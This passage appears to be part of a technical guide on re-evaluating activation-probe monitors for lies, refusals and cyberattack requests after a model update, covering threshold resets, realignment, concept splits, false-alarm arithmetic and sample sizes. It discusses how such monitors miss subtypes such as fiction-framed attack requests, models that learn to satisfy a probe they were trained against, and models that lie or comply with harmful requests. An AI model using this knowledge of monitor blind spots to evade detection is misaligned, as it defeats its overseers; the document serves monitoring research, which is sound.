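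The owner sets one threshold on ordinary harmless traffic, for example at 1% false alarms, and reports recall at that threshold for each subtype. AUC isn't enough because it can be high even when recall at the chosen threshold is low. On the eight models with hidden goals that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the probe had a median AUC of 0.91 but caught a median of only 40% of the lies at a threshold meant to allow 2% false alarms. The owner should report the share of near misses flagged separately, because mixing them into ordinary traffic would make the false-positive rate depend on how many of them the test included.

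The test also needs a text-only baseline trained on the same examples and set to the same false-positive rate. If the baseline catches nearly as many cases of some subtype as the probe does, the probe's good results on that subtype after an update will be weak evidence that the model still represents the concept the same way.

While the old model is still available, the owner should save the model's activations on the test set and on several thousand unlabelled prompts that cover every subtype, which realignment will need. The owner should also train a separate probe for each subtype on the old model, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether a split was new.

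### Six measurements after a change

When the new model arrives, the owner scores the same test cases in six ways:

| Measurement | Model | Probe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old | Original | Original |
| Frozen | New | Original | Original |
| Threshold reset | New | Original | Reset |
| Realigned | New | Original, reading activations mapped to the old model's coordinates | Reset |
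| Refitted, broad | New | Retrained on the original examples and labels | Reset |
| Refitted by subtype | New | A separate probe for each subtype | Reset for each probe |

Resetting the threshold means using harmless inputs that are not in the test set to choose it again, so that the false-positive rate returns to its original target. The broad refit should use the original training examples, layer and settings, because otherwise any improvement could come from better data.

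Duan compared frozen, realigned and refitted probes on the same held-out examples, and Shire and Kim reset thresholds after real updates. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for separate subtypes, but on only one model. Combining these methods lets the monitor's owner see how much performance each repair recovers for each subtype.

### What each gap suggests

If resetting the threshold restores recall, the update has probably shifted the scores without changing their order much. The comparison has to include false alarms, because an update that raises every score can increase both the frozen monitor's recall and its false alarms. Resetting the threshold would then lower recall while correcting the false alarm rate. The new threshold can also be wrong if the harmless inputs used to set it don't resemble actual traffic.

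If realignment recovers much more than resetting the threshold does, the likely cause is drift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives further evidence that realignment can work. In small models, a linear map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations restored old probes in all nine cases tested, including probes moved between separately trained models. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

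A concept may have split even if realignment succeeds. Suppose direct and fictional requests both moved the old model's activations along one direction, v, but move the new model's along two perpendicular directions, v₁ and v₂. A general linear map can send both v₁ and v₂ to v, so the old probe works on both kinds of request again. A rotation can't do this, because it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so both kinds of map are worth trying. If only the general map works for some subtype, the subtypes may have moved apart, although Dingeto's results suggest that rotations often fall short for other reasons.

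The owner should also check that the map depends on a real correspondence between the models by refitting it on mismatched pairs, as Duan did. The prompts in each mismatched pair must be unrelated. In a similar control, Dingeto shifted the data by one row and got a result above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from the same document. Shifting the data by half the dataset fixed this.

If a broad refit does much better than realignment, the map may have been poor, or the new probe may have found a different signal, such as a phrase that happens to match the labels. Because of the second possibility, the owner needs the text-only comparison here too.

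The best sign that a concept has split is a subtype that the refitted broad probe misses but a probe trained on that subtype catches. The gap may have existed before the update, so the owner also needs subtype probes trained on the old model. The broad probe may also have missed the subtype only because its training data had few or no examples of it, as with the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues studied. In that case, a single probe trained with more of those examples could be enough.

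When even a subtype's own probe does much worse than it did on the old model, the new model may have lost the information, though this is the hardest conclusion to establish. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tracked a probe that identified which item a prompt had paired with a given name while a model underwent reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. They warn that these figures don't establish how much of the drop came from rotation and how much from lost information. The refitted probe may have had too few examples, or the information may have moved to another layer or become nonlinear. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe after every layer and reported the best result, which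 reduces the risk of missing information that has moved to another layer. An owner who does this should choose the layer on separate validation data, since the best of many noisy results tends to be too high.

The frozen and realigned results are of little use if developers used the probe's score to train the new model. The model may have learned to satisfy that probe, as in the harmfulness experiments in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

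### One broad probe or several narrow ones

After finding a split, the owner can keep one broad probe and accept the gap, run a narrow probe for each subtype, or train one broad probe on examples of every subtype. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining specialized probes but didn't test a combination.

Using several narrow probes can raise the false alarm rate, because any one of them can flag a harmless input. If each of five probes flags 1% of harmless inputs, together they flag 1% if they all flag the same inputs, 4.9% if their errors are independent, and 5% if they never flag the same input. Finer categories require more probes, which can raise the rate further. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained 55 probes for different kinds of harm, with ten harmful prompts for each. If all 55 were used as alarms, which the paper doesn't propose, and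 each had a 1% false alarm rate with independent errors, together they would flag 42% of harmless inputs.

Someone running five independent probes has to set each to a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to keep the total at 1%, which lowers recall. Suppose each narrow probe separates its own subtype from harmless inputs with a d′ of 3, and scores follow bell curves of equal width. Each probe then catches 75% of its subtype at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 55% at 0.2%. A single broad probe set to 1% would also catch 55% of each subtype if its d′ on each were 2.45. These d′ values correspond to AUCs of about 0.98 for the narrow probes and 0.96 for the broad one.

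This is at or near the worst case for narrow probes, because real probes often make the same mistakes. The owner can use this overlap by calibrating the probes together. For each input, the owner converts every probe's score into the number of standard deviations above its average for harmless inputs, takes the largest, and applies a single threshold to it. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared this rule with separate thresholds for several jailbreak signals. The joint threshold did at least as well in every setting and needed no extra training. Those signals were not probes for subtypes, but the same reasoning about false alarms applies.

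Subtype labels can help even if the owner wants one alarm. A classifier can assign a probability to each subtype and add them up to get the probability of an attack. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows that its training loss has two parts:

fine loss = broad loss + loss from confusing one subtype with another

Suppose a classifier gives a fictional attack request a probability of 0.6 of being a fictional attack, 0.3 of being a direct attack and 0.1 of being harmless. The fine loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The broad loss is only −ln 0.9, or 0.11, since the classifier gives the input a 90% chance of being some kind of attack. The remaining loss, about 0.4, comes from uncertainty about which kind. Training on the finer labels can improve the broad decision when the boundaries between subtypes largely agree with the boundary between attacks and harmless inputs, but it may cause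 more errors in that decision when they don't.

A broad probe trained on every known subtype is therefore a good first choice if it detects each subtype nearly as well as that subtype's own probe. Otherwise, narrow probes with a joint threshold are probably better. They also show which kind of problem caused an alarm, but the owner has to retest each of them after every update.

### An invented example

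All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a monitor for cyberattack requests. It trained the probe on direct requests and requests spread over several messages, and left out requests disguised as fiction as a test. Its test set has 200 cases of each subtype and 10,000 ordinary requests. After a model update, it gets these results:

| Measurement | Direct requests caught | Multi-message requests caught | Fictional requests caught | Ordinary requests flagged |
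|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 78% | 70% | 1.0% |
| Frozen | 59% | 45% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Threshold reset | 74% | 62% | 29% | 1.0% |
| Realigned | 88% | 76% | 33% | 1.0% |
| Refitted, broad | 91% | 77% | 35% | 1.0% |
| Refitted by subtype | 92% | 80% | 86% | 1.0% for each probe |

Resetting the threshold recovers about half of the loss on direct and multi-message requests. Realignment recovers nearly all of the rest, so the loss on these two subtypes probably comes from both a shift in the scores and drift. The small differences among the last three rows could easily be noise.

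For fictional requests, the threshold and realignment help only a little. The broad refit still catches just 35%, compared with 86% for a probe trained on fictional requests. That gap of 51 points was only 14 on the old model, where the narrow probe caught 84%. The new model's activations still contain the information needed to detect these requests, but the model now seems to represent them further apart from the others. A text-only classifier trained on fictional requests catches only 20% of them, so the narrow probe isn't just recognizing their vocabulary.

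The company could have missed this if it had looked only at pooled recall. If 80% of the attacks in its pooled test set had been direct, 15% multi-message and 5% fictional, pooled recall would have been 87% at baseline and 86% after the broad refit.

The company then compares its options:

| Option | Direct | Multi-message | Fictional | Ordinary requests flagged | Near misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
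| Original broad probe, refitted | 91% | 77% | 35% | 1.0% | 4% |
| Three narrow probes, each at 1% | 93% | 82% | 87% | 2.6% | 9% |
| Three narrow probes, joint threshold | 86% | 70% | 78% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Broad probe trained on all three subtypes | 89% | 76% | 81% | 1.0% | 4% |

With the total false-alarm rate held at 1%, the broad probe trained on all three subtypes does slightly better on each than the narrow probes, though 200 cases are too few to establish differences of three points. The narrow probes look best only when the company ignores false alarms. The company chooses the broad probe because it works about as well and is easier to maintain. Until the broad probe is ready, the company can use the realigned monitor, which needs no new labels, and send fictional requests that mention hacking to a language model for review.

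The decision leaves the company without a held-out subtype. Good results on the three kinds of request the probe was trained on don't show how well it would do on a fourth, so the company has to collect another kind of attack before the next update.

### When the label depends on what the model does

For a label such as "refused" or "lied", the owner has to run the new model and label its replies before measuring anything.

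*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a modified model that complied with 19 of 20 harmful requests, even though its refusal direction was unchanged and its activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. If a refusal monitor were tested on this model with the original model's refusal labels, it would appear to work, but its predictions would be wrong for almost every harmful request.

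The owner should also take activations and labels from the same run, and test every setting users will have. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would take more resources or access than a task needed. With written reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference that could be chance. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. Internal readings, taken with reasoning off, moved steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. If someone compared those readings with answers given after reasoning, correct warnings could look like false alarms.

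Labels from a language model need checking by hand, because small error rates have a large effect when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are lies. A judge that recognizes every lie but mislabels 2% of the honest replies would mark 69 replies as lies, 19 of which are honest. A monitor that correctly flags just the 50 real lies would then appear to have a recall of 72%.

Collecting examples of rare behaviour also takes many prompts. Llama-3.3-70B gave in to the user 8.5% of the time in the tests by Ying and colleagues, so finding 200 sycophantic lies would take about 2,350 prompts. If the next version gave in half as often, finding 200 would take twice as many prompts.

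*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning a model to lie more often may produce only simple kinds of deception, such as a reflex, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes. Cooney and colleagues therefore checked for evidence of what the model believed before they counted a reply as a lie.

When the new model writes its own replies, the six measurements no longer compare the two models on the same test cases. One solution is to run both sets of replies through both models. If the probe fails on the new replies in both models, the kind of behaviour has probably changed. If it fails on both sets only in the new model, the representation has probably changed. This test works best for labels that depend only on the text. Whether a statement is a lie also depends on the model's beliefs, so a lie written by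 the old model may not contradict anything the new model believes.

### How many examples

A monitor that catches 90% of its test cases could have a noticeably different true recall. These are the 95% intervals by Wilson's method, which Duan also used:

| Cases caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |

The number applies to each subtype. A test set with 1,000 attacks but only 20 fictional ones can't show much about fictional requests.

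Measuring a change is easier when the monitors for both models score the same cases. Suppose recall falls from 90 of 100 to 80 of 100 because the new model's monitor misses 12 cases that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time. If each monitor had scored a separate set of 100 cases, the same fall would be borderline evidence.

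Kaplan also recommends stating the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. In this example, that is about 10 percentage points with 100 cases, and halving it to 5 would take 400 cases. A test on 100 cases could therefore easily find "no significant change" despite a real loss of several points.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions and counted questions, not paraphrases, as independent evidence. If results for paraphrases of the same question correlate at 0.5, then 180 prompts made from 30 questions provide about as much information as 51 independent prompts.

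Testing for false alarms takes much larger samples. If the true false-positive rate is r, the chance of seeing no alarm in n harmless inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with r = 0.1% gives n of about 3,000, so an owner who sees no alarms in 3,000 harmless inputs can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. One alarm raises that bound to about 0.16%, and the owner would then need about 4,750 inputs in total, with no further alarms, to bring it back to 0.1%. Even a monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would raise at least one alarm in 3,000 inputs 78% of the time.

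Choosing a threshold requires many harmless inputs too. If the owner sets the threshold at the score that 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs reach, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. If recall appears to change after the owner resets a threshold, this uncertainty may be part of the reason.

The owner can check the whole procedure with what Kaplan calls a null test. For a monitor, this would mean running the six measurements with the old model also used in place of the new one, and refitting the probes from new random starting points. Any gap between the refits and the baseline shows how much they can differ when the model hasn't changed. For behaviour labels, the owner would also generate and label two separate sets of replies from the old model.

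### Making a model split a concept on purpose

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they deliberately made a model split a concept and tracked a broad monitor through the change. Ying and colleagues studied post-training, which changes many things at once. A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of the split.

Researchers could start with a small model that refuses all requests for restricted records, both medical and salary records, and answers similar requests for public ones. They would train a broad probe for restricted requests, set its threshold and freeze it. Then they would fine-tune two copies of the model on the same requests with the same two responses, a refusal and a request for a manager's code:

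- In the split copy, the right response depends on the kind of record. The model has to refuse requests for medical records and ask for a code when the request is for salary records.
- In the control copy, the right response depends on something unrelated, such as whether the request mentions a date.

Both copies have to learn a new distinction, but only the split copy has to treat the two subtypes differently. If the broad probe's recall fell much more in the split copy, the split would be the likely cause. A similar fall in both would suggest ordinary drift. If recall stayed high in both, the model might have added the finer distinction while keeping a common signal for restricted requests, and splitting a concept would be less dangerous to monitors than it sounds.

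The researchers would also need to confirm that the split copy had separated the subtypes. They would train a probe to tell restricted medical requests from public ones, then test it on salary requests. If this transfer got worse in the split copy while a probe trained on salary requests still worked, the subtypes would have separated. This is a better check than showing that a probe can tell medical from salary requests, because a language model probably represents those topics differently from the start. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* used a similar design, training a probe on rules that a model had kept and testing it on rules that training had removed. Saving the model at many points during training would show whether the broad monitor failed at the same time as the subtypes separated.

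They could also vary the strength of the split by changing the share of examples in which the response depends on the kind of record, while keeping the amount of training the same. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in this way. The order of training may also affect the strength of the split. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) taught small models two copying tasks and found that the models strongly represented which task they were doing after an imbalanced curriculum, but not after a balanced one.

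A simpler experiment could use splits that occur naturally as a network learns. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that a network can first learn to separate animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and later individual items. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found a similar order in a two-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. Researchers could train an "animal" probe early, freeze it, and test whether it still works on both birds and fish after the network has learned to tell them apart. This would be an easier test for the probe than post-training that pushes a model to treat two kinds of lie differently, because the network still needs the distinction between animals and plants.

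In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers would know which copy contained a split. They could give both copies to someone who didn't know, and see whether that person could reach the right diagnosis from the six measurements.
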